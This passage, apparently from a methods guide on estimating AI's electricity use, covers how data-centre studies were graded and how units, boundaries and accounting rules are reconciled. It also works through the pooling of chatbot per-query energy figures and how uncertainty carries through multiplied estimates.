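| Medium | 5 | 12 | 400 |
| Medium-high | 4 | 7 | 353 |
| High | 8 | 12 | 335 |
| Not assessed | 6 | 10 | 437 |

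Estimates from the low-graded studies ranged from 480 to 2,000 terawatt-hours, and those from the high-graded studies from 210 to 440. (One chapter of the review counts seven high-graded studies with 11 estimates instead of eight with 12, but gives the same range and average.) Most of the difference is between the low-graded studies and all the others. Weighted by number of studies, the average for the 22 studies graded low-medium or better is about 365 terawatt-hours, only 9% above the average for the high-graded studies alone. Adding the seven low-graded studies raises it to about 520. An analyst who doubts the finer distinctions can therefore ignore them, but leaving out the lowest group has a large effect.

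Kamiya and Coroamă report that the type of model was a good predictor of a study's quality. Proxy extrapolations received the lowest grades, and their estimates for 2023 averaged 790 terawatt-hours, against about 390 for bottom-up models and 365 for mixtures of methods. The researchers' affiliation was not a good predictor, since low-graded studies came from Huawei, McMaster University and the Shift Project, among others, and high-graded ones came from a similar mix of companies, universities and public bodies. However, they note that the reports consulting firms and investment banks had published over the previous year, apart from Deloitte's, tended to be of lower quality or disclosed too little to grade.

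### How far to trust the grades

The finding about model type follows partly from the grading criteria, which included model type. Kamiya and Coroamă state before presenting any grades that proxy extrapolations are generally considered low quality. The only reason they give for grading Liu and colleagues' study "low" is that it relies mainly on extrapolation. Other criteria also affected the grades. A 2019 study by Bordage, which was not an extrapolation, got a "low" for its small and unrepresentative set of assumptions.

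The narrow range of the high-graded studies is not fully independent evidence, because the results sometimes influenced the grades. Kamiya and Coroamă marked down a US estimate by Boston Consulting Group partly because its baseline looked wrong to them. If graders penalise figures that look wrong, the figures that keep high grades will be closer together.

A fairer test is to compare old projections with later evidence. According to Mytton and Ashtine, Masanet and colleagues' 2020 bottom-up study projected 209.6 terawatt-hours for 2023, which is probably the source of the lower end of the high-graded range. Kamiya and Coroamă's calculation from company reports gives about 340. The bottom-up projection was almost 40% too low, while the average low-graded study was about three times too high. This supports the preference for bottom-up models, though it also shows that a highly graded projection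 can go out of date. Model type seems to matter much less for estimates of past years. In Mytton and Ashtine's collection, the medians for 2010 were 196 and 203 terawatt-hours for the two types, while for 2030 they were 974 for extrapolations and 511 for bottom-up models.

Other experts would grade differently. Wang, Han and Wei (2025), in *Building Accurate Energy-Use Statistics for Data Centers*, call bottom-up estimation unreliable. They note that utilisation of computing equipment ranges from under 10% to nearly 100%, that laboratory tests of servers don't represent real workloads, and that errors can grow as the factors are multiplied. They would rather link each registered data centre to its electricity meter. These are good reasons for collecting better data, but Wang and colleagues don't compare bottom-up totals with metered ones, so they don't show how large the errors are.

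Subjective grading also makes it hard to rule out inconsistency. Kamiya and Coroamă gave IDC a "high" even though its public summary doesn't disclose the method, while they left several consultancies ungraded for the same omission. IDC's figures for 2022 were 382 terawatt-hours in one publication and 320 in another. The pair also gave a "high" to a 2024 European study that Kamiya co-wrote with Bertoldi, but only a "low-medium" to a study by EDNA, which commissioned their review. They don't report how often their independent grades matched, which would have been a simple check on consistency. They do publish a short reason for each grade, so readers can dispute individual grades.

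Their final check was the comparison of three methods mentioned earlier, which gave these ranges:

| Method | Central estimate (terawatt-hours) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| High-graded global studies | 335 | 210–440 |
| Sum of regional estimates | 360 | 290–470 |
| Company reports, scaled up | 340 | 300–380 |

The three approaches that Kamiya and Coroamă call largely independent share sources besides Masanet and colleagues' model. IDC and SemiAnalysis appear among the high-graded studies both for the world and for the United States, which makes up about 40% of the regional sum. The high-graded global studies also overlap, because the International Energy Agency and the International Telecommunication Union relied on an earlier version of Masanet and colleagues' model.

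Kamiya and Coroamă recommend an overall estimate of 300 to 380 terawatt-hours, which is the same as the company-based range, the narrowest of the three. The width of that range comes only from the assumed market share of the 60 companies and the small allowance for the remaining types of data centre. It doesn't include any uncertainty in the 200 terawatt-hours for those companies' data centres, although that figure is partly guessed. If it could be 10% too high or too low, the range would widen to about 280–405 terawatt-hours.

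## Converting units, boundaries and definitions

After selecting sources, an analyst must still make their figures consistent with the equation and with one another. There are five kinds of mismatch. Dimensions differ when figures measure different physical quantities, such as power and energy. Counting units differ when sources use the same name for different objects. System boundaries differ when one source includes equipment that another leaves out, and accounting rules differ when two companies record the same sale in different ways. The fifth kind is a simple error, such as a missing factor of a thousand.

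Some mismatches between measurements can't be fixed by conversion. For example, an estimate of jobs exposed to AI can't be converted into an estimate of jobs lost, because exposure describes a job's tasks, not how employers will respond to AI.

### Dimension: from energy to capacity

People often describe data centres by their capacity in gigawatts, while energy statistics give terawatt-hours a year. Smith and colleagues convert their central projection for the United States in 2030 from one to the other:

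649 terawatt-hours ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 74 gigawatts on average

74 gigawatts ÷ 50% utilisation ≈ 148 gigawatts of grid connection

The first step is exact, but the second needs an assumption about utilisation, which here means a data centre's average draw as a share of the maximum it has arranged to take from the grid. Operators arrange for more than they normally use because they need backup equipment and must allow for maintenance. Smith and colleagues put current utilisation at around 50% but note that it is poorly documented and that the industry is trying to raise it. The same 649 terawatt-hours would need 185 gigawatts of connection at 40% utilisation and 106 gigawatts at 70%. The larger result is 1.75 times the smaller, a wider spread than between the team's highest and lowest electricity scenarios.

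The assumption also affects the growth rate. Smith and colleagues calculate that connections would have to grow by 17.4 gigawatts a year from 2024 to 2030, which is correct if utilisation stays at 50%. If it rose to 70% by 2030, about 10 gigawatts a year would be enough.

Even within one study, the same conversion factor doesn't work for every scenario. In one scenario, AI servers work harder and draw more power when idle, which raises total use to 782 terawatt-hours. The equipment is the same as in the central case, so the required connection is still 148 gigawatts and utilisation rises to 60%. An analyst who applied the central case's 50% utilisation would get 179 gigawatts, about 30 more than needed.

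Ambiguous terms also make conversion harder. "Capacity" can mean the computing equipment a building can support, the grid connection for the whole site, or the power stations needed to supply it. "Utilisation" can also mean how hard the servers are computing, which Smith and colleagues put at 20% for AI servers answering queries in 2030. Dividing 74 gigawatts by that 20% would give 370 gigawatts, a meaningless figure.

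### Counting unit: dies, packages and racks

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell-generation AI chips (GPUs) outside China. He was counting dies, the individual pieces of silicon, and each Blackwell package that customers buy contains two. Epoch AI counts packages, so it converts his figure to 3 million.

The conversion from dies to packages is exact, but skipping it would have distorted comparisons with other figures. Epoch AI's model, which divides Nvidia's revenue by estimated prices, gives 2.54 million Blackwell packages. That is about 15% below Huang's figure once it is converted to 3 million packages, and errors in the assumed prices could explain the gap. Compared with the unconverted 6 million, the model's estimate would have looked too low by more than half. Huang also gave a figure of 4 million for the previous generation,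 Hopper, whose chips have one die each. A reader who compared the 6 million directly with the 4 million would conclude that Blackwell had outsold Hopper by half, although it was still behind in packages.

Sources also define a server differently. Nvidia's NVL72 is a rack that holds 72 GPUs. Smith and colleagues count it as 18 servers with four GPUs each, but in the price estimates that Epoch AI collected, the whole rack is one server costing over $3 million. Multiplying the first source's server count by the second source's price would overstate the cost of these systems 18-fold.

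Forecasters sometimes change the unit to keep up with the technology. Analysts at IDC told the Berkeley Lab team that they essentially forecast future high-end GPUs as equivalents of one Nvidia model, the B300, based on the number and size of the dies. H100-equivalents are based on rated speed instead, so the two units aren't interchangeable. Recent forecasts of AI chip shipments in 2030 are up to 50% lower than earlier ones, and Smith and colleagues attribute some of the reduction to this change in unit. Revenue forecasts rose substantially during 2025 because the market was moving to fewer, more powerful and more expensive chips, so a reader who saw only the unit counts might have wrongly concluded that demand was collapsing.

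### Boundary: a gigabyte over the internet

Two early estimates of the energy needed to send a gigabyte over the internet, 136 and 0.0064 kilowatt-hours, differ by a factor of about 20,000. Efficiency gains explain only about a factor of ten of that difference. Coroama and Hilty (2014), in *Assessing Internet Energy Intensity*, trace the higher estimate to a 2004 study by Koomey and colleagues.

*Electricity Intensity of Internet Data Transmission* (Aslan, Mayers and colleagues, 2017) found that the electricity used per gigabyte in developed countries had halved about every two years since 2000. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 2<sup>3.5</sup>, or about 11, over the seven years between the two estimates.

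The same trend shows that both estimates contribute to the rest of the gap. Aslan and colleagues calculated 0.06 kilowatt-hours per gigabyte for 2015, counting the core of the network and the fixed lines to homes and offices. Extending their trend back to 2000 gives about 11 kilowatt-hours, so the estimate of 136 is at least 12 times too high for that boundary in 2000 or any later year. For 2014, when Coroama and Hilty published their review, the trend gives 0.085 kilowatt-hours, so the estimate of 0.0064 is at least 13 times too low.

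Coroama and Hilty find that estimates of the internet's electricity use per gigabyte diverge mainly because they study different years and because only some include end devices, such as the computer that receives the data. They would leave end devices out, because the people who control them usually don't control the network. The internet's total electricity use should equal its use per gigabyte times the number of gigabytes, but *Investigating the Inconsistencies among Energy and Energy Intensity Estimates of the Internet* found that the two figures differed by a factor of 5 to 26 in existing assessments. It attributes the gap to how assessments treat access networks (the last stretch of line to the user) and to the opposite biases of top-down and bottom-up models.

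Aslan and colleagues disagree about the models. They were surprised to find that the choice of method was not a major source of error, and that boundaries, assumptions and the year of the data mattered more. The disagreement may be smaller than it seems, since a bottom-up model that omits some equipment in effect uses a narrower boundary.

An analyst can adjust for the year with the halving rate, at least for developed countries. Adjusting for the boundary means subtracting the end devices or adding the access network, which is possible only if the source lists the electricity use of each part. If the source gives only a total, the analyst has to find another source or widen the range.

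Even when boundaries match, a figure per gigabyte is an average and doesn't show how much electricity one more gigabyte would add. *Energy consumption of data transfer* argues against using such figures to predict how changes in internet use will affect energy use.

### Accounting rule: OpenAI's revenue

In September 2026 news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $70 billion. In October they reported about $50 billion for the same month. Mills (2026) explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the higher figure came from information investors had received. That figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by the method its rival Anthropic uses.

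Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue from sales through cloud companies differently. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for an Anthropic service, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), the choice depends largely on whether a company regards itself as the principal in the sale or as an agent. The principal controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivery. Both companies comply with US accounting rules.

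The conversion is simple to write down:

gross revenue = net revenue + partners' share of the sales

But the partners' share is different for every company. KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that cloud partners receive about 16% of each dollar Anthropic earns through them, and that these sales made up half of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. Switching to net revenue would therefore lower Anthropic's total by about 8%, in line with the 6–10% that a person familiar with its finances gave Axios.

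We can't apply this percentage to OpenAI. The $20 billion difference is 29% of $70 billion, so even if every OpenAI sale had gone through a partner, the partners would have to keep 29 cents of each dollar to explain the difference. Many customers pay OpenAI directly, so the partners' cut would have to be even larger, unless the difference has other causes. The source in the Reuters story said only that the difference arose "mainly" from the attempt at a comparison.

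The rule matters when an analyst adds up an industry's revenue. If a cloud company keeps $16 of a $100 Anthropic sale, adding Anthropic's gross $100 to the cloud company's $16 gives $116, although customers spent only $100. Adding the net figures, $84 and $16, gives the right total.

"Annualised" revenue can also mislead, because it often means one month's revenue multiplied by 12. OpenAI's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $6.7 billion, or about $27 billion at a yearly rate, little more than half the September figure. For a company growing this fast, annualised revenue is a poor substitute for the revenue it earned over a year.

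### Plain slips: bits, bytes and cubic metres

In October 2019 a member of the Shift Project, a French think tank, told the news agency AFP that watching half an hour of online video emits 1.6 kilograms of carbon dioxide, as much as driving 3.9 miles. In *Did The Shift Project really overestimate the carbon footprint of online video?*, Efoui Hess and Geist (2020) explain on the think tank's behalf that their colleague worked out the number in his head during the interview, using a spreadsheet designed for global averages. The spreadsheet contained 3 megabytes per second instead of 3 megabits. A byte is eight bits, so the corrected figure is 0.2 kilograms. They add that the error did not affect the think tank's published reports, which used a different calculation.

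Efoui Hess and Geist attribute 90% of the gap between their colleague's figure and an estimate by George Kamiya, then at the International Energy Agency (IEA), to this slip. That is true if one subtracts the estimates. The IEA's updated analysis, *The carbon footprint of streaming video* (2020), converts the original figure to 6.1 kilowatt-hours per hour of video and the corrected one to 0.78, against the agency's own estimate of 0.077. The slip therefore multiplied the figure by about 8, but the corrected figure is still about 10 times the IEA's. Ratios are the better comparison here because the estimate is calculated largely by multiplying quantities together.

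The rest of the gap comes from assumptions. The IEA considers the Shift Project's electricity figures about 50 times too high for networks and about 35 times too high for data centres. It considers the figure for viewing devices too low by a factor of about four, because the think tank assumed that people watch only on phones and laptops, while 70% of Netflix viewing is on televisions. The IEA's own estimate fell from 82 to 36 grams of carbon dioxide per hour between February and December 2020, as Kamiya adopted newer data and calculated the networks' electricity use per viewing hour instead of per gigabyte.

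A slip can also come from the source itself. In her book *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao wrote that a data centre Google had proposed in Cerrillos, Chile, could use over a thousand times as much water as the municipality's 88,000 or so residents. In a correction, Hao (2025) explained that she had relied on a government document that gave residential water use in litres when the numbers were in cubic metres, each of which is 1,000 litres. The corrected calculation is:

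169 litres per second × 31,536,000 seconds ≈ 5.33 billion litres a year

5.33 billion ÷ 5.10 billion litres used by residents ≈ 1.045

Andy Masley, who heads an effective altruism organisation in Washington (Undark, 2025), had found the error by dividing the residents' supposed water use by the number of residents. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, Masley (2025) got 0.2 litres per person per day, a small fraction of what an adult needs to drink. With the correct unit, the result is about 159 litres, close to the 180 litres he gives as the Chilean average.

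The slip obscured two other mismatches. One is that the ratio of 1.045 compares a maximum with actual use, since 169 litres per second is the most Google would be allowed to draw. Masley points to Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, which used about 20% of a similar allowance, and would reduce the figure accordingly. Hao declined to apply a discount because there is no scientific consensus on its size and companies sometimes ask for more water later. One site is weak evidence for a conversion factor, but it would be very unusual for a site to draw its maximum every second of the year. The ratio is best read as an upper limit under the proposed allowance, which is consistent with Hao's wording, "could use".

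The other mismatch was in a projection for AI worldwide. Hao had written that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. That figure is for withdrawal, which includes water that power stations take from a river and return, so she changed the verb to "use". The study she cited put consumption, mostly evaporation, at about a tenth of withdrawal.

### A routine for catching mismatches

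Analysts can catch most of these errors by writing the unit beside every number, cancelling the units, and comparing the result with a known total. The unit should include what is being counted. "6 million dies × $33,000 per package" visibly doesn't cancel, whereas "6 million GPUs × $33,000 per GPU" looks fine. Abbreviations should be spelled out, since Mbps and MBps differ by one capital letter:

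3 megabits per second × 3,600 seconds per hour ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1,350 megabytes per hour

Only a comparison with a known quantity, in this case how much water a person uses, could have exposed Hao's error. Checking that the units cancelled would not have helped, because her source had the wrong unit label and the litres still cancelled.

The same kind of check works for the chips. Six million packages would have brought in $198 billion at $33,000 each, the low end of Epoch AI's price range for the most common Blackwell version. Nvidia's entire AI computing revenue was $111 billion in the nine months to October 2025, and Blackwell had earned only about $11 billion in the quarter before that period. Three million packages would have brought in $99 billion, which is consistent with those revenues.

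IEA's figures allow a similar test for streaming. Netflix had 167 million subscribers, who watched an average of two hours a day. At 6.1 kilowatt-hours per hour, they would have used about 740 terawatt-hours a year, more than the roughly 450 that the agency gives for all the world's data centres and data networks together. The corrected figure of 0.78 kilowatt-hours gives about 95 terawatt-hours. It passes the test despite being ten times the agency's estimate for streaming, because a comparison with such a large total catches only very large errors.

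The known total must also have the same boundary as the estimate. The IEA notes that the corrected Shift Project figure implies 200 times more electricity than the 0.45 terawatt-hours Netflix reported for 2019. But Netflix's figure leaves out viewers' televisions and most of the network. The agency's own estimate of 0.077 kilowatt-hours per hour of streaming implies 9.4 terawatt-hours, about 20 times what Netflix reported. Netflix's figure should be compared only with the data-centre part of the agency's estimate, which the agency puts at 5%, or 0.47 terawatt-hours. The two figures agree, but this doesn't confirm the estimate, because the agency calculated the data-centre part from Netflix's reported figure.

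## Combining several measurements of the same quantity

Even after conversion, an analyst may have several different values for one input. Medical researchers and physicists have standard formulas for combining such values. These formulas assume that the studies measured the same quantity, were independent and reported realistic errors. Published figures about AI rarely meet all these conditions, so the analyst has to decide whether to pool them at all.

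### The pooling formulas

The simplest method is the inverse-variance weighted mean. Each study reports a value x with a standard error s, and its weight is one over the square of that error, as Cochrane's *Introduction to meta-analysis* teaches reviewers of medical trials. With Σ for a sum over all studies:

w = 1/s²

pooled value = Σ(w × x) ÷ Σw

standard error of the pooled value = 1 ÷ √Σw

Suppose two laboratories measure the power draw of the same type of server as 100 ± 10 watts and 140 ± 20 watts. The first result gets four times the weight of the second, and the pooled value is 108 ± 9 watts. The pooled error depends only on the stated errors, so it is smaller than either laboratory's even though the two results are 40 watts apart.

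Cochran's Q measures the disagreement that this error ignores:

Q = Σ[w × (x − pooled value)²]

If the stated errors explain all the differences among N studies, Q should be about N − 1. In the example it is 3.2 instead of 1. I² converts this into a percentage:

I² = (Q − (N − 1)) ÷ Q, or zero if that is negative

I² estimates how much of the variation between results is heterogeneity, meaning differences beyond what the studies' own errors explain. Here it is 69%, but two studies are too few to establish much, and chance alone would produce a Q this large about 7% of the time. I² also doesn't measure how big the differences are. If every study is extremely precise, I² can be close to 100% even when the results differ by a trivial amount.

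There are two common ways to allow for heterogeneity. The Particle Data Group, which compiles measurements of subatomic particles, assumes that all the studies understated their errors by the same factor. It multiplies the pooled error by

S = √(χ² ÷ (N − 1))

where χ² is the same quantity as Q. It does this only when S is greater than 1. In the example S is 1.8, so the result becomes 108 ± 16 watts.

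A random-effects model assumes instead that the true value differs from study to study, with a standard deviation of τ. The weight becomes 1/(s² + τ²), and a common estimate of τ² is

τ² = (Q − (N − 1)) ÷ (Σw − Σw² ÷ Σw), or zero if that is negative

This gives a τ of 23 watts and a pooled value of 116 ± 20 watts. The pooled value moves towards the less precise result because adding τ² to every study's variance makes the weights more equal. Cochrane (2022) points out that small studies therefore count for relatively more. Random effects suit chatbots because their energy use actually differs, whereas the scale factor suits a constant of nature, for which conflicting results can't all be right.

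### Published values for a chatbot query

Most figures published since 2025 for a short text query are between 0.2 and 0.5 watt-hours, roughly a tenth of the older 3 watt-hours.

In February 2025, Epoch AI estimated the energy used per reply by GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model. It assumed a reply of 500 tokens, 100 billion active parameters (the model's internal numbers used for each token), and two FLOP per parameter per token. That makes 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP, which takes an H100 about one second at 10% of its rated speed. At 1,050 watts, including the server and building, this uses about 0.3 watt-hours. Other plausible assumptions gave results from about 0.1 to 4 watt-hours.

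In a June 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the average query" uses about 0.34 watt-hours. He didn't explain what the figure included or how OpenAI had calculated it.

Google's August 2025 paper *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) put the median text prompt in the Gemini app at 0.24 watt-hours of energy. The AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours, the servers' ordinary processors and memory 0.06, idle machines 0.02, and cooling and other building overheads 0.02.

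*Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) reports a median of 0.31 from simulated queries to three large open models. It also lists two academic figures. Jegham and colleagues estimated 0.42 for GPT-4o from the speed of its replies, and the ML.ENERGY benchmark measured a median of 0.21 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

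Some of these figures can be converted to Google's boundary. The 0.31 figure leaves out spare capacity. Oviedo and colleagues add 31% for that only when they scale up to a whole fleet. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026) breaks the 31% down into factors of 1.08 for uneven demand, 1.10 for backup machines and 1.10 for networking. Google leaves out networking, so the converted figure is 0.31 × 1.08 × 1.10, or 0.37.

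ML.ENERGY measures only the GPUs. In Google's data, total energy is 1.72 times chip energy, which would raise the 0.21 figure to 0.36. The right factor may be higher for other systems. In *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), a test of a coding agent on a two-GPU server, the GPUs drew only 56% of the server's power, which implies a factor of 1.8 before counting cooling.

| Source | What the figure describes | Published (Wh) | Harmonised (Wh) | Assumed error |
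|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | GPT-4o, 500-token reply, calculated | 0.30 | 0.30 | 40% |
| Altman | "Average" ChatGPT query, method unknown | 0.34 | 0.34 | 40% |
| Elsworth and colleagues | Median Gemini text prompt, measured | 0.24 | 0.24 | 10% |
| Oviedo and colleagues | Median for three large open models, simulated | 0.31 | 0.37 | 40% |
| Jegham and colleagues | GPT-4o, 300-token reply, estimated | 0.42 | 0.42 | 40% |
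| ML.ENERGY | Median for Llama 3.1 405B, GPUs measured | 0.21 | 0.36 | 20% |

The errors in the last column are illustrative, because the sources don't give standard errors for these values. Oviedo and colleagues give a range of 0.16 to 0.60 for the middle half of their simulated queries, but this mostly reflects differences between queries rather than uncertainty in the median. Other mismatches remain. OpenAI hasn't said whether Altman's "average" is a mean or a median, and neither OpenAI nor Google has said how long its typical reply is.

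Measurements made on different hardware are also hard to harmonise. Oviedo and colleagues convert measurements on Nvidia's B200 chip to the older H100 by multiplying energy by 2.8, the B200's speed advantage. But the B200 also draws more power, so its energy advantage is smaller than its speed advantage. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two chips directly at equal response speeds and found that the B200 used a median of 35% less energy, which implies a factor of only about 1.5. Results for individual models ranged from 82% less energy to 53% more.

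### How the answer depends on what goes in

Errors in these figures are better described as ratios than as differences, so the calculation uses logarithms. An error of 10% becomes a standard error of about 0.1, and the last step converts the pooled value back to watt-hours. The inverse-variance formula gives 0.27 watt-hours for the six harmonised values. The table shows random-effects results for the same six and for four other selections.

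| Values included | Pooled value (Wh) | 90% interval | I² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six harmonised values | 0.29 | 0.24–0.34 | 12% |
| The same six as published | 0.25 | 0.22–0.28 | 0% |
| Harmonised, without Google | 0.36 | 0.28–0.45 | 0% |
| Harmonised, with an average of many open models in place of Llama 3.1 405B | 0.25 | 0.16–0.38 | 82% |
| Harmonised, plus an estimate of 18.9 for GPT-5 | 0.58 | 0.28–1.2 | 95% |

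The unharmonised values agree more closely than the harmonised ones. ML.ENERGY's figure leaves out part of the server, which happened to bring it close to Google's, so a low I² is not evidence that the measurement boundaries match.

Google's figure gets 67% of the weight in the inverse-variance mean and 55% in the random-effects mean because of its assumed error of 10%. With equal weights, the six values would give 0.33. A world total requires different weights, based on each service's number of queries, because a company's measurement can be very precise even if the company handles few of the world's queries.

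The fourth row depends on which models count as chatbots. Chung and colleagues' average for text conversation is 184 joules per reply across all the open models they tested for it on the B200. That is 0.05 watt-hours for the GPUs alone, or 0.09 after conversion. The average includes models much smaller than those behind the main commercial chatbots. Because heterogeneity is so high, the interval for the mean gives little information about any single service. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, recommend prediction intervals to show the variation between studies. Here, a simple 90% prediction interval for another service would be about 0.09 to 0.66 watt-hours, though six studies are too few to estimate that range well.

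The estimate in the last row comes from researchers at the University of Rhode Island. Electronics Media's *AI's Power Demand* reports their range in watts and their average in watt-hours. Adding this one value doubles the pooled result. The Particle Data Group's method would instead give 0.32, with an interval of 0.18 to 0.58. Neither interval comes close to the GPT-5 figure of 18.9, so neither summarizes all seven values reasonably. The analyst should find out whether that figure describes longer replies or contains an error.

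A written rule such as "short text queries to large models under commercial conditions" would exclude the average of the open models and include the GPT-5 estimate only if the model's replies were short. It would give about 0.3 watt-hours per query for 2025 systems. Google reports that its median energy use per query fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, so even a good pooled estimate can quickly go out of date.

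### Why a median doesn't give a total

Multiplying Google's median of 0.24 watt-hours per prompt by a billion prompts gives 0.24 gigawatt-hours. The true total is the mean multiplied by the number of prompts, and the mean is almost certainly higher than the median.

Google's figure also differs from an ordinary median. Elsworth and colleagues calculate the average energy per prompt for each model in the app, rank the models from lowest to highest, and report the average for the model that serves the middle prompt. Suppose 51% of prompts go to a model that averages 0.24 watt-hours, 39% to one that averages 0.5 and 10% to one that averages 4. The reported median would be 0.24 watt-hours, but the mean would be 0.72. If 2% of prompts then moved from the first model to the second, the reported median would rise to 0.5, while the mean would rise by less than 1%.

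Simulations give an idea of how far the mean exceeds the median. Oviedo and colleagues calculate that a billion queries would use 0.73 gigawatt-hours, or 0.73 watt-hours each, which is about 2.4 times their median of 0.31. Their allowance for spare capacity and networking accounts for a factor of 1.31, and the difference between mean and median accounts for the remaining 1.8. Garland and Heneghan's simulated requests have a median of 0.297 watt-hours and a mean of 0.797, a ratio of 2.7, and the top 10% of requests use 58% of the energy. Multiplying Google's figure by 1.8 to 2.7 gives a mean of 0.43 to 0.65 watt-hours. This adjustment is rough and probably too large, because Google has already averaged the long and short prompts within each model.

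Even a correct mean can give a wrong total if the mix of requests changes. Garland and Heneghan modelled AI use at Australian universities, where AI agents make calls in addition to those people make. In their scenario for current use, multiplying the number of calls by the median electricity per call accounted for 33% of the electricity used, and multiplying by the overall mean accounted for 89%. In a 2030 scenario with heavy use of agents, the shares fell to 14.5% and 39%, because agents' calls often include much longer inputs. These percentages are illustrative, because the task mix and the number of agents' calls are assumptions.

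### Objections to Google's figure

In *Big tech’s selective disclosure masks AI’s real climate impact*, Ketan Joshi, a critic of the technology industry's climate claims, argues that Google should have published the mean, the range or the whole dataset. Joshi also objects that Google's figure covers only text, although the company promotes video generation, and that Google gave no total for its AI services.

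Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few unusual prompts can strongly affect the mean, making it a poor description of a typical user's prompt. They excluded external networks and users' devices because Google doesn't control them, and networking inside the data centre because they estimated that it is negligible for a text prompt. They left training to future work.

These are good reasons to avoid the mean when describing a typical prompt. But the prompts that make the mean unstable also account for much of the electricity, which is a reason to publish the mean for anyone who needs a total. The paper states that small groups of prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy, so Joshi is wrong that Google doesn't indicate the direction of the skew. But it doesn't give the size of the skew.

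The objection about video could matter a lot. Chung and colleagues measured 7 to 320 watt-hours of GPU energy per generated video. At 140 watt-hours per video, adding one video for every thousand median text prompts would double the total chip energy.

### When pooling is wrong

Some figures called "energy per query" measure different things. Luccioni and colleagues report GPU energy of 0.06 to 3,426 watt-hours per thousand queries across models, but the lowest figure is for a tiny language model that can't hold a conversation. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) reports 99 to 3,590 joules of GPU energy per prompt (0.03 to 1.0 watt-hours) for small models on consumer hardware. Those results are useful to someone who runs a model at home, but they aren't evidence of how much energy ChatGPT uses.

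Test conditions can affect measured energy use as much as the choice of model does. The AI Energy Score benchmark measured 1.72 watt-hours per query for Llama 3.1 70B, while ML.ENERGY measured 0.04. Oviedo and colleagues note that AI Energy Score tested the model without batching (processing many queries together) and without the serving software that commercial services use. An average of the two results would not be a good estimate of energy use in either setup.

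Shared sources are harder to spot. Garland and Heneghan took their building overheads, power assumption and fleet factor from Oviedo and colleagues, so their median of 0.297 isn't independent confirmation of that study's 0.31. The worked example therefore leaves their value out. The values it keeps aren't fully independent either, because the example uses Google's ratio to convert ML.ENERGY's result. The three estimates of data-centre electricity for 2023 also share sources, so pooling them as if they were independent would make the interval too narrow.

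Pooling also fails when the values come from different populations. In Chung and colleagues' tests, text conversation averaged 184 joules per reply and solving problems with step-by-step reasoning averaged 4,625. Pooling the two averages in logarithms with equal weights gives about 920 joules, which is five times the conversation average and a fifth of the reasoning average. Pooling studies of how much AI speeds up different tasks creates the same problem.

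Coding agents use more energy still. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The 752 tasks involved nearly a billion tokens, 95% of which were earlier text that the agent read again from memory. The estimated total was about 250 kilowatt-hours under one energy model and about 10 under another, which ignores the text the agent reads. That is 330 or 13 watt-hours per task, as much as about 1,100 or 44 short chats at 0.3 watt-hours each. No one has checked either energy model against metered energy for such long inputs. The estimates differ because the two energy models represent the computation differently, and averaging the results wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

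### What to do instead

One option is to use only the study that best matches the question. For a typical Gemini text prompt in May 2025, Google's measurement is better than any pooled value, because the other studies describe different systems. But the estimate then depends on a single source, in this case a company reporting on itself.

Another option is to report separate cases. Oviedo and colleagues give a median of 0.31 watt-hours for ordinary queries and 3.9 for long ones with a median output of 5,000 tokens. A planner can use both figures without knowing how common long queries will become, but needs the number of queries of each kind to estimate total energy use.

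If the shares are roughly known, the analyst can blend the distributions. For request types with shares p, means μ and standard deviations σ:

overall mean = Σ(p × μ)

overall variance = Σ[p × (σ² + μ²)] − (overall mean)²

In Garland and Heneghan's simulation, ordinary chat averages 0.261 watt-hours per request and deep problem solving averages 5.464 watt-hours. If 95% of requests are chat and the rest are deep problem solving, the overall mean is 0.52 watt-hours, and the 5% use just over half the energy. Oviedo and colleagues also sampled from whole distributions and found that making 10% of queries long raised the energy for a billion queries from 0.73 to 1.7 gigawatt-hours.

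These formulas don't work for medians. To find the median of a blend, the analyst has to draw values from each distribution in proportion to its share, pool the draws, and take the middle value.

Blending also works for rival estimates of the same quantity. Suppose two studies put a service's energy use at 0.1 and 1 watt-hour per query, each with an error of 20%. The inverse-variance formula, applied to the logarithms, gives 0.32 watt-hours with an error of 14%, a precise estimate that neither study supports. An equal blend instead puts half the probability near 0.1 and half near 1. The weights in a blend express a judgement about which study is more likely to be right, and the analyst should state them.

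## Carrying uncertainty through the calculation

Once each input has a range, the analyst needs a range for the total. Multiplying all the low ends together and then all the high ends usually gives too wide a range, as in the toy estimate of chatbot electricity. Logarithms give the right range for simple products, and analysts use simulation for anything more complicated.

### Multiplying uncertain factors

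Uncertainty about a factor in a product is often best expressed as a ratio. Suppose an analyst estimates that a service handles a billion queries a day, but the true number could be as low as half or as high as twice that. This range is symmetrical around the estimate on a logarithmic scale, though not on an ordinary one. Logarithms also turn a product into a sum, and the variance (squared standard deviation) of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances.

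A quantity is *log-normal* if its logarithm follows the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If the natural logarithm has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then:

median = e<sup>μ</sup>

mean = e<sup>μ + σ²/2</sup>

90% interval = median ÷ k to median × k, where k = e<sup>1.645σ</sup>

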